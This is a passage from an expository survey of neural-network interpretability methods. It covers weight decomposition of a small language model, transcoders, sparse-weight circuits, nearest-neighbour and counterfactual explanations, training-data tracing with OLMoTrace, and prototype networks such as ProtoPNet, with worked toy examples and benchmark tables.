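However, requiring the output to stay nearly the same under every combination may be too strict. Suppose 100 inactive pieces each add noise to a score, half +0.1 and half −0.1. The noise normally cancels, but an optimiser could remove the negative half and raise the score by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues would still call these pieces unimportant. In their final tests, they therefore made the optimiser use the same values of r_c for every text in a batch, so it had to find a systematic flaw rather than exploit the noise in one text.

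### Results on a small language model

The test model had four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million were in the 24 matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores. VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were important at each token position.

To see how much these pieces capture, Bushnaq and colleagues removed Δ and ran the model under different masks. They compared its prediction loss with the original model's loss at earlier points in training. If a masked model predicts text as well as the original did 10% of the way through its training, it recovers 10% of the pretraining compute.

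| Pieces switched on | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The percentages exaggerate small increases in the loss because a model improves slowly late in training. An increase of just 0.01 is equivalent to losing almost 18% of the compute. Still, the 205 or so pieces that supposedly matter at a token recover only 11.8%. Random masks do better because they leave the other pieces on at half strength or more, on average, so those pieces must contribute something.

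Bushnaq and colleagues think their results compare well with the 10% for GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, because VPD decomposes every layer and the autoencoder only one. The comparison is loose, since the models differ enormously in size and may not have used their training compute equally efficiently.

The adversarial test showed a more serious problem. After the optimiser had searched for bad masks for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Giving all 50,277 vocabulary tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most about 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore makes the model much worse than one that guesses uniformly.

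Bushnaq and colleagues reply that researchers are unlikely to choose such combinations in practice. That may be enough for a single edit. But they don't know how much robustness researchers need to combine explanations of individual inputs into an account of the whole model, or whether this decomposition has enough.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four of the model's MLPs with transcoders and compared the results with VPD's. VPD increased the prediction loss less for a given number of active parts, under all three ways they counted the parts. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match the output of each layer.

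When VPD and the transcoders were both trained to match the final output, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best transcoders did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained in. For example, transcoders that received the original model's activations as inputs raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

When each of these transcoders instead received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as evidence that VPD is closer to the original computation. But part of VPD's stability may come from its training, which masks a different random selection of matrices at each step. A fairer test would train the transcoders on an equally varied mixture.

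VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times the original number of pieces, it always used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them by this test's criterion. Transcoders used nearly all their features, however many they had.

The pieces VPD finds can vary between runs even when their number is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with several random seeds and matched each piece's directions with the closest ones in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, well above the 0.13 for untrained pieces. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent, scoring 0.81 if each covered one layer and 0.61 if they were cross-layer, but transcoders trained on the final output scored below VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a network may have many equally good decompositions.

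VPD's clearest advantage over standard transcoders is that it also splits the attention matrices. The score that determines how much one token attends to another becomes a sum over pairs of pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. In the model's second layer, one pair is important on nearly every token and directs attention to recent tokens in several heads. Another pair links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it", sometimes wrongly, as when the "it" belongs to an unrelated sentence. Because one pair can act across several heads, studying each head separately can split up a single operation.

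### How the model chooses "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this prediction by keeping only the components that mattered for it. They used gradients to draw arrows between these components, so the resulting graph, like the attribution graphs for transcoders, describes how the components influence one another on a single prompt.

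When the prediction had to survive adversarial masks, 150 pieces remained. The two strongest routes to "her" make sense. One starts at "princess", where pieces in the first layer respond to words associated with women, among other things. Attention in the last layer then carries this information to "lost", where it raises the score for "her". The other route starts at "lost" and uses third-layer pieces that respond to verbs and favour pronouns. Removing the last piece of the first route from the original model changed its top prediction to "his".

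Without the adversarial requirement, only six pieces remained, and they followed almost exactly these two routes. On their own, they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's. They also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". The six pieces look like a complete and very short explanation.

Adversarial masks on the remaining pieces reduced the probability of "her" to less than 0.0005, so the six-piece circuit is incomplete. The six pieces are enough to produce the word when everything else is off, but they can't stop other parts of the model from making other words more likely. Many earlier methods for finding circuits don't use adversarial masks, so their small circuits may be incomplete in the same way. Even with all 150 pieces protected, adversarial masks lowered the probability to 0.443, so the larger circuit is also incomplete.

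The same analysis for "The prince lost" gave a circuit of 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess prompt. The six-piece version for "his" relied on pieces that were less specific to gender. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with those six pieces, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts "his" by default and "her" only when the prompt indicates a woman.

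### Editing a piece by hand

A researcher can edit a rank-one piece by changing only what it writes. In the toy network, piece B reads x2 and writes (1, −1). If its write direction becomes (1, 1), the network treats x2 exactly as it treats x1. The output for (0, 1) falls from 2 to 1, while the output for (3, 0) remains 3 because x2 is 0 and B contributes nothing.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons. They found six pieces in the third layer that were active on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but hardly at all on the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of these pieces with a direction that raises the score for the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

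Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small trained matrix to the existing weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA made the same change with fewer side effects than the edit, near emoticons and across the dataset. With 10 examples, it had fewer side effects near emoticons but more across the dataset. They had used the chosen piece to find the training examples, so the decomposition helped both methods.

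Editing the piece by hand had the expected effect, which supports the interpretation of the piece. The result is weak evidence that researchers can edit models this way in general, since Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked the example because the model seemed to have a few pieces exclusively for emoticons.

These results all come from the method's developers, at the interpretability company Goodfire and the research training programme MATS. They trained the language model, the decomposition and the transcoders used for comparison, and they have published their code so others can rerun the tests. Applying the method to larger models may take a lot of compute. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model.

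### Training with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a network whose weights are simple from the start. Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of the weights to be zero throughout training, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its ability to do the task.

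In one task, the network had to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double ones. An attention head then used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. A reader can follow this circuit connection by connection, without first learning a new set of features or components.

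Bushnaq and colleagues studied a similar task, in which their ordinary model had to close an angle bracket, and found a circuit of 158 pieces. The circuits differ in size partly because the two groups tested them differently. Gao and colleagues replaced the removed parts with their average activations and didn't search for the worst combination of removals. Without adversarial masks, the angle-bracket circuit shrank to 14 pieces.

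Gao and colleagues found that making a model's weights sparser made its circuits simpler and easier to understand but made the model less capable. Larger models had a better trade-off between interpretability and capability, but keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. A sparse model's circuits also don't show how an existing model does the same task, though Gao and colleagues reported preliminary results on adapting their method to existing models.

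## Showing similar past cases and near cases decided differently

Features, transcoder connections and pieces of a weight matrix need interpreting before they explain anything. If the input is a photograph of a goldfinch, a photograph of another goldfinch is easier to understand because it is the same kind of thing. The simplest explanation by example measures the distance from the input to every case in the training data and shows the closest few, called its nearest neighbours. Which cases are closest depends on the numbers used to compute the distance.

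### One query with two nearest neighbours

The toy network has the hidden neurons h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the output 2·h1 − h2. Suppose the query is (1, 3) and the training data contain two other cases:

| Case | Hidden activations | Output | Distance in the input | Distance in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query (1, 3) | (4, 0) | 8 | – | – |
| (2, 3) | (5, 0) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
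| (−1, 5) | (4, 0) | 8 | 2.83 | 0 |

The query's nearest neighbour is (2, 3) in the input and (−1, 5) in the hidden layer. After the first layer, the network processes (−1, 5) and the query identically, so (−1, 5) describes the network's behaviour better. But it makes a puzzling explanation, because it has neither number in common with the query, only the sum, 4. The case (2, 3) looks more relevant because it has the same x2 as the query, but it could mislead a reader into thinking that x2 = 3 was what mattered.

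Most methods since Caruana and colleagues' therefore compare something that the network computes, such as hidden activations, instead of the raw input.

### Comparing every layer

The last hidden layer may have lost much of the information in the input. Another option is to look for neighbours at every layer, as Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, do. For each new input, their algorithm finds the 75 training cases with the most similar activations at each layer and collects their labels. For each possible label j, it then counts the neighbours that have a different label:

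α(x, j) = Σ_layers (number of neighbours whose label is not j)

Suppose a network has three layers and the algorithm uses only five neighbours per layer. If three, four and five of them are goldfinches, the count for "goldfinch" is the number of neighbours that are not goldfinches, 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. If 40% of the labelled cases held back from training have a count of 3 or more, "goldfinch" scores 0.4. The algorithm predicts the label with the highest score, which is called the prediction's credibility.

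On photographs of house numbers, this algorithm was 90.9% accurate, compared with 90.6% for the original network. Its credibility scores were also low when the training data offered little support for a prediction. When Papernot and McDaniel gave images of letters to a network trained on handwritten digits, the average credibility was 6%, while the network's own output probabilities averaged 33%. Readers can tell from a low score that there are no good precedents, which they would not learn from seeing only the closest training images.

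Neighbours at different layers can also show where a decision went wrong. Papernot and McDaniel tested images with small changes designed to fool the network. Many neighbours in the early layers still had the correct label. Under one attack on handwritten digits, the algorithm classified 94.4% of the images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the network alone. The algorithm is not a reliable defence, since an attack aimed at the first layer succeeded on 70% of house numbers, though it often made the images ambiguous to people too.

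### Weighting what matters to the network

Keane and Kenny define a twin system as a network that makes predictions, paired with a separate nearest-neighbour system that explains them. Both use the same data, and the nearest-neighbour system measures distance by giving more weight to features that have more influence on the network's predictions. If a network that predicts house prices depends heavily on location and only slightly on the number of rooms, a larger house on the same street may count as more similar than an identical house across town.

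The Korean group that developed early twin systems tried several ways to get these weights. One was to set an input to zero, record how much the output changed, and average the change over the training data. This gives every query the same weights, although an input's importance can vary from query to query. In the toy network, setting x1 to zero changes the output by 2 at (1, 3) and by 4 at (3, 1). The group found that choosing weights separately for each query worked markedly better. However, Keane and Kenny point out that the group's method for doing this used a network trained for that purpose, so it couldn't explain an existing one.

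Later twin systems compare contributions instead of activations. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes calculating each contribution by multiplying an activation by its weight towards the predicted label. In the toy network, the query's contributions are 8 and 0. One case has hidden activations (5, 0) and another has (4, 1.5). The first is closer to the query by activations, but the second is closer by contributions, which are (10, 0) for the first and (8, −1.5) for the second. The second case's output of 6.5 is also closer to the query's output of 8 than the first case's 10. In one of the paper's examples, a network mistakes a handwritten 6 for a 1, and the nearest case is a 1 that shows why.

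Poché and colleagues describe a version that compares heatmaps, so two photographs are similar if the same pixels contributed to their scores. But heatmaps can differ for cases that the network treats alike. With gradient × input, the toy query's two inputs contribute 2 and 6, those of (2, 3) contribute 4 and 6, and those of (−1, 5) contribute −2 and 10. The nearest neighbour is (2, 3) again, even though (−1, 5) has the same hidden activations as the query. The result also depends on the heatmap method and inherits its problems.

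### Testing the measures of similarity

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 measures on six datasets of images, text and tables, using three tests:

- The randomisation test ranks the training cases by similarity to a query, first with a trained network and then with a randomly initialised one. A measure fails if the rankings are similar.
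- The same-label test checks whether the closest training case has the label that the network gave the query.
- The subclass test first merges the original labels into two random groups and trains a network to predict the group. It then checks whether the closest case to a cat, for example, is another cat and not just another member of the cat's group.

Some of the average results were:

| Measure | Randomisation | Same label | Subclass |
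|---|---|---|---|
| Input, straight-line distance | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Last hidden layer, straight-line distance | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All hidden layers, cosine | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, which compares two cases by their gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The cases are similar if training on them would push the weights in similar directions.

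Gradient cosine's near-perfect result on the same-label test is less impressive than it looks, because the gradients are computed from a loss that already includes each case's label. For a simple linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that gradient cosine is the similarity of the inputs times the similarity of the prediction errors, and the second factor is never negative when the labels match. On the subclass test, where the labels reveal much less about the answer, gradient cosine did only slightly better than comparing all the hidden layers.

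The last hidden layer did no better than the raw input on the subclass test, probably because a network that only has to predict the group can discard much of what distinguishes its members by that layer. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the explanation. If a network treated cats and frogs alike, a frog would be a faithful neighbour for a cat, even if the match looked odd. Hanawa and colleagues checked that their networks distinguished the subclasses, but they describe both label tests as tests of plausibility.

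Influence functions, which were designed to estimate the effect of removing a training example, did badly at finding similar cases because they give high scores to cases with very large gradients. If the query's vector has length 1, a good match with length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 scores 0.9, but an unusual case with length 20 and a similarity of 0.1 scores 2. The same few unusual cases therefore kept appearing for unrelated queries.

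Only the randomisation test concerns faithfulness, and it is easy to pass, because even a measure that ranked the training cases at random would pass it. Similarly, a heatmap of random noise passes the equivalent test.

### Which resemblance mattered

Even with a good measure, a person looking at the neighbours can't tell which shared property made them neighbours. Poché and colleagues give the example of two red, round objects. A person may assume the colour matters when the network uses only the shape. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) notes that non-experts have trouble with one kind of twin system in unfamiliar subjects.

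Papernot and McDaniel discuss a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an image network had labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had suggested that his skin colour influenced the label. The ten nearest training photographs with that label showed seven black and three white basketball players. But many of the photographs also shared a ball in the air, white clothing and similar arm positions with the Obama photograph, so they were compatible with several explanations. Because all ten were labelled "basketball", some of these similarities may just be typical of basketball photographs.

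When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket", and the neighbours were now white tennis players on grass. This is good evidence that the ball mattered, although it doesn't rule out an effect of skin colour. The evidence came from changing the photograph, and the neighbours only suggested what to change.

### The closest case with another label

A counterfactual example builds this kind of comparison into the explanation. If f(x) is the label that the network gives x, Poché and colleagues define the counterfactual for a query q as

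CF(q) = the x that minimises dist(q, x), where f(x) ≠ f(q)

Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, give the example of a customer who is refused a loan and learns that the bank would have approved one with a shorter term. A semi-factual example instead shows how much could change without affecting the decision. The bank might tell the same customer that it would have refused the loan even if her income had been higher. The corresponding formula is

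SF(q) = the x that maximises dist(q, x), where f(x) = f(q)

Suppose the toy network labels an input "high" if its output is above 7 and "low" otherwise. The query (1, 3) has an output of 8, so it is labeled "high". If the closest stored case labeled "low" is (1, 2), with an output of 6, the comparison is easy to interpret because only x2 differs. But a photograph of a siskin differs from a photograph of a goldfinch in thousands of pixels, and the reader again has to guess which difference mattered.

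A generated counterfactual can be much closer. Near the query, the toy network's output is twice the sum of the inputs, so the label changes when the sum falls from 4 to 3.5. The closest point with that sum is (0.75, 2.75), about 0.35 away. Changing only one input can give (1, 2.5), which is slightly farther away, at 0.5, but easier to understand. Minimising the distance and minimising the number of changes can therefore give different explanations.

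Poché and colleagues trace counterfactuals in explainable AI to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) and find that almost all later methods generate their examples. Generating examples works reasonably well for small tables. For images, the closest point with another label may look identical to the query, like the images designed to fool a network. Such an image meets the definition of a counterfactual but explains nothing to a person. Methods that aim for more realistic images generate them with another neural network, so the explanation depends on a second model that is also hard to understand, and the images still aren't reliably plausible.

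Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, found that many common datasets contain few good counterfactuals, meaning stored cases that are close to the new case but were decided differently. Their solution uses pairs of stored cases that differ in only a few features and have different labels. Suppose two past customers had the same income and age, but the bank refused one a five-year loan and approved a three-year loan for the other. For a similar new customer who wants a five-year loan, the method keeps her income and age, copies the three-year term and runs the model on the result. If the model approves the loan, this case is her counterfactual. It is artificial, unlike a stored case, but it differs from her application only in the feature that differed between two real customers.

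### Why a borderline case can be more useful

The formula for semi-factuals doesn't work well if taken literally. In the toy network, (50, 60) is also "high", with an output of 220, but it doesn't help explain the decision for a query at (1, 3). Poché and colleagues therefore argue that a semi-factual should lie in the direction of the nearest decision boundary, where the label changes. A better choice is (1, 2.6), whose output of 7.2 shows that the label would still be "high" if x2 fell from 3 to 2.6.

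According to Poché and colleagues, researchers working on case-based explanation had already noticed that the most similar case may not be the best to show. A near-copy of the query with the same label shows only that the model is consistent. A borderline case supports a stronger argument, because if the case (1, 2.6) is high enough, the query (1, 3) should be too. One early method, KLEOR, searched for semi-factuals between the query and its nearest neighbour with another label, and could show both the semi-factual and that neighbour. Another method approximated the decision boundary around the query by altering the inputs, then chose stored cases close to that boundary.

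This argument assumes that moving away from the boundary makes the label safer, which isn't always true. Suppose a model labels body temperatures between 36 and 38 degrees "normal" and everything else "abnormal". A patient at 37.9 is normal and one at 38.1 is abnormal, but not everyone below 37.9 is normal. KLEOR's developers recognised that a line between two cases can cross the boundary several times. A pair of cases on either side shows that the boundary lies between them, but doesn't show its shape.

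### Making the examples part of the prediction

Dodge's more basic objection, in *Position* (2022), is that most models don't decide by comparing cases. A trained network applies its weights without looking up any training example, so an explanation based on similar cases describes a procedure the network didn't follow. Dodge considers such explanations sound only for nearest-neighbour classifiers and similar models.

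Similar past cases can even contradict the prediction. In an earlier study, Dodge and colleagues explained predictions of reoffending by reporting what had happened to people with identical recorded features. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of those people had the predicted label. Dodge adds that the same distance between two cases can matter a great deal near the decision boundary but make no difference far from it, and that two people may look alike only because the data leave out an important difference.

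The objection is weaker for neighbours in the last hidden layer, since two cases with the same activations there must get the same output. But it is a good reason to consider models that use examples to decide, such as Papernot and McDaniel's algorithm, which uses the neighbours' labels to choose its own. The neighbours therefore explain the algorithm's prediction, but not necessarily the original network's, which may differ.

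In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) likewise pass a network's activations to a nearest-neighbour classifier. Each prediction is a weighted sum of training labels. If five neighbours have a weight of 0.2 each and four are goldfinches, the score for "goldfinch" is 0.8. Their method could explain predictions with few training examples and without losing accuracy, but accuracy could depend heavily on which layer they used.

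In *Provenance Networks*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025) train a network to name training examples directly. In the simplest version, the network has one output per training image and learns to identify each image by its number. For a new image, it picks the training image with the highest score and predicts that image's label. The chosen example therefore determines the label, but identifying individual images conflicts with learning what a class has in common. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, this network classified only 30.3% of images correctly. When half of its training targets were other images of the same class, accuracy rose to 65.1%, but it identified only 47.3% of its training images.

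A version with two branches avoids much of this conflict. One branch predicts the class and the other identifies a training image, and training minimises the sum of their losses. On CIFAR-10, this network classified 83.2% of images correctly and identified 99.4% of its training images. The second figure measures how well the network recognises images it has already seen. A new photograph has no correct match among the training images, so this figure doesn't show that the image selected for it contributed to the prediction.

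The branches share their early layers, but the class branch doesn't use the image that the other branch names, so Dodge's objection applies again. The branches can also disagree. In a test with 30% of a handwritten-digit dataset, the class branch was 98.9% accurate, but the first image named by the other branch belonged to the right class only 79.7% of the time, so they disagreed on at least 19% of the images.

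Size is another problem, since the single-branch network's final layer alone needs about 123 million weights for 60,000 training images. Kayyam and colleagues suggest covering only a representative subset of the data, but then the network can never return the other images as examples.

### Matching a language model's text to its training data

Language models have far too many training examples to give each one its own output, but exact text is easy to search for. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages of a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. The tool works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public. The largest model's data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

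The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds every passage of the answer that occurs in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It keeps the most distinctive matches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which are usually long or contain rare words.
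3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole prompt and answer.

The first step is fast because the tool has an alphabetical index of the text that follows every position in the training data. To find the longest match for "the princess lost her slipper", it looks up where the phrase would fall in the index. The entry that shares the most opening words with the phrase must be next to that place, so one lookup is enough. Retrieving the matches and documents for an answer of 458 tokens took 4.46 seconds on average.

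In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the tool finds web pages with the same words as the model's claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. In another, the model solves a competition problem, and the tool finds a calculation from the solution in the data used for the model's final training. But the documents it finds are often only loosely related to the conversation. Another language model, whose ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's, rated their relevance from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

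Exact matching also misses close copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on program code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match, leaving short fragments that occur in many programs. The tool did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first.

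The matches may fall outside the most important part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on a model's answers to moral questions and found that 86% of the matching tokens were in the reasoning, 12% in the explanation and only about 1% in the decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so its low share is unsurprising, but readers can learn little about the judgement from so few matches.

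Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The model may have learned the date of the Space Needle from hundreds of other pages with different wording, and might have given the same answer without the matching page in its training data. Similarly, a network trained without the goldfinch photograph nearest to the query might still label the query "goldfinch".

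## Comparing an input with learned prototypes

Unlike the goldfinch photographs nearest to a query, prototypes stay the same from one query to the next. A few typical cases can summarise a whole dataset, and a network can also compare each new photograph with stored prototypes and use the results to choose a label.

### Typical cases and the cases they miss

Someone who sees only typical goldfinches may conclude that all goldfinches look like that. In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough to summarise complex data. Their method, MMD-critic, also picks criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

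MMD-critic needs a similarity measure, k, such as one that is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. It looks for prototypes with a low maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the data:

MMD² = mean k(data, data) − 2 · mean k(data, prototypes) + mean k(prototypes, prototypes)

The middle term lowers the total when prototypes resemble many cases, and the last term raises it when prototypes resemble each other. Suppose a dataset has 20 goldfinches: 9 in summer plumage, 8 in winter plumage and 3 juveniles. For simplicity, let k be 1 for birds in the same group and 0 for birds in different groups. One summer and one winter prototype give 0.385 − 2·0.425 + 0.5 = 0.035. Two summer prototypes give 0.485, which is much worse because a lower total is better.

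To find criticisms, the method subtracts each case's average similarity to the prototypes from its average similarity to the data. The difference is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 for a summer bird, −0.10 for a winter bird and 0.15 for a juvenile. The juvenile becomes the criticism because its difference has the largest absolute value. Juvenile goldfinches have no red face, which a reader could not learn from the two prototypes.

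Kim and colleagues labelled new cases by their nearest prototype and got results competitive with other methods. In a small pilot study, the prototypes and criticisms also helped people understand the data. However, the prototypes and criticisms summarise a dataset. A network is involved only if k is computed from its activations, and even then the prototypes play no part in its decisions.

### How ProtoPNet builds a score

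Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built the comparison into the classifier in *This Looks Like That*. Their prototypical part network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. It learns from image labels alone, so nobody has to mark where a face or wing is.

ProtoPNet starts with ordinary convolutional layers, which detect patterns at each position in an image. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes a version in which these layers turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors. Each vector nominally represents a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. A prototype is a vector of the same length, and each class has its own set of prototypes, often ten.

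For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to all 49 patch vectors and converts each distance into a similarity:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small positive number ε prevents division by zero. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so the number of matching patches has no effect. A class's score is a weighted sum of these highest similarities.

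Suppose goldfinches and siskins have three prototypes each, every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, and ε is 0.0001. The birdwatcher's photograph might give these results:

| Prototype | Class | Smallest d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red face | Goldfinch | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Yellow wing bar | Goldfinch | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Pale beak | Goldfinch | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Yellow wing bar | Siskin | 0.50 | 1.10 |
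| Streaked flank | Siskin | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Black cap | Siskin | 4.00 | 0.22 |

The total is 4.70 for "goldfinch" and 2.01 for "siskin", so the network labels the bird a goldfinch. The explanation shows each prototype next to the patch that matched it best, with the prototype's contribution to the total. The software highlights that patch by enlarging the 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and displaying it as a heatmap.

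*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, describes three stages of training. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes while the weights of the final layer stay fixed. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) explains that two terms are added to the usual classification loss: one pulls some part of each image towards a prototype, and the other pushes the image away from prototypes of other classes.

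At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers, with no image to show a reader. The projection stage replaces it with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same class. For instance, a learned prototype of (0.9, 0.2) might become (0.8, 0.3), the vector of a patch showing a goldfinch's face. This changes the similarity scores, and for a new patch at (1, 0.2) the score falls from 4.61 to 3.04.

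The last stage therefore refits the final weights, which started at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. A penalty on their size pushes many of them to zero. If the −0.5 weights had stayed, the goldfinch score above would be 3.69, and the explanation would have to include the fact that the bird also looks somewhat like a siskin.

*Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2026) adapted the design to climate and satellite data. Each variable, such as a wind or temperature map, has its own prototypes. The network can also learn to weight each similarity by its position, because the same pattern can mean different things in different parts of a map.

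ProtoPNet's explanation is both a decomposition and an explanation by example. The score of 4.70 is an exact sum, so it needs no relevance rule, and every term comes with a real training patch. Dodge's objection to explaining decisions with similar cases, that most models never compare cases, doesn't apply because ProtoPNet computes its score by comparing the input with learned prototypes.

But *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) points out that the terms would add up exactly in any network with a linear last layer. The sum shows how much each similarity contributed, but not that the "red face" term depends on a red face. A person chose that name after looking at two patches, while the network only computed a distance between two vectors.

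### What two patches have in common

As with whole photographs, a reader can't tell which shared property made two patches match. Two patches can even have similar vectors without looking alike to a person.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tries to explain prototypes by examining how changes to properties such as colour affect the similarity. If removing the colour lowered the wing bar's similarity from 1.61 to 0.4, the caption could say that the match depended mostly on colour. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) cites work by Hoffmann and colleagues in which ProtoPNet had trouble with compression artefacts, which a person would hardly count as a change to the bird.

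A later network, LucidPPN, separates colour from shape and texture so that a reader can see which one matched. According to *OPAL* (2026), LucidPPN depends on another model to find the parts. Other designs show several matching patches for each prototype, which makes it easier to guess what they have in common. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) objects that part-prototype networks still don't learn an image of the prototype. Projection supplies a photograph that produces the right vector, but much of what the photograph shows may be irrelevant to the network.

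### Changes outside the highlighted patch

The heatmap can also highlight the wrong place, because enlarging the 7-by-7 map doesn't account for how each layer mixes information from neighbouring positions into each of the 49 vectors. After many layers, the vector at the position of the bird's face can depend on its wing or on the thistles behind it.

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) tests the problem directly. It draws a box around the region that the most active prototype highlights, then searches for small changes to the pixels outside the box that disturb the result as much as possible. If the explanation were right about the location, these changes would have no effect on that prototype's score. The benchmark measures several things:

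- Activation change is the percentage change in the prototype's similarity.
- Location change is how far the highlighted box moves, from 0% if it stays in place to 100% if the old and new boxes don't overlap.
- Rank change is how many places the prototype moves in the ranking of all prototypes by similarity.
- Accuracy before and after the changes shows whether they affect the labels too.

Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, report these results for several networks, including their own:

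| Network | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoQuant (convolutional) | 6.8% | 11.7% | 0.34 | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| InfoDisent (transformer) | 0.11% | 0.37% | 13.7 | 83.7% | 67.2% |
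| ProtoViT (transformer) | 2.9% | 21.7% | 1.3 | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| ProtoQuant (transformer) | 0.07% | 20.3% | 0.23 | 85.2% | 84.9% |

A drop of 23.7% would take the red face's similarity from 2.40 to 1.83 without any change to the highlighted patch. This is close to a worst case, since an optimiser chose the changes to the rest of the image. Still, it contradicts the simple interpretation of the picture, that the network used only this patch.

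InfoDisent shows why one measure isn't enough. Its leading prototype hardly changed or moved, yet accuracy fell by more than 16 percentage points, the most of any network in the table. Other prototypes must have changed enough to alter the labels. In the transformer version of ProtoQuant, the score is stable but the box moves a lot. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate heatmap methods. That is plausible, but it means the picture is unreliable even when the score is steady.

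ProtoQuant gets its stability by leaving a pretrained network unchanged and learning a fixed set of prototypes, or codebook, from the network's patch vectors. It then learns how strongly each prototype counts towards each class. Some of the stability probably comes from the pretrained network, though ProtoQuant also did better than ProtoViT, another transformer design.

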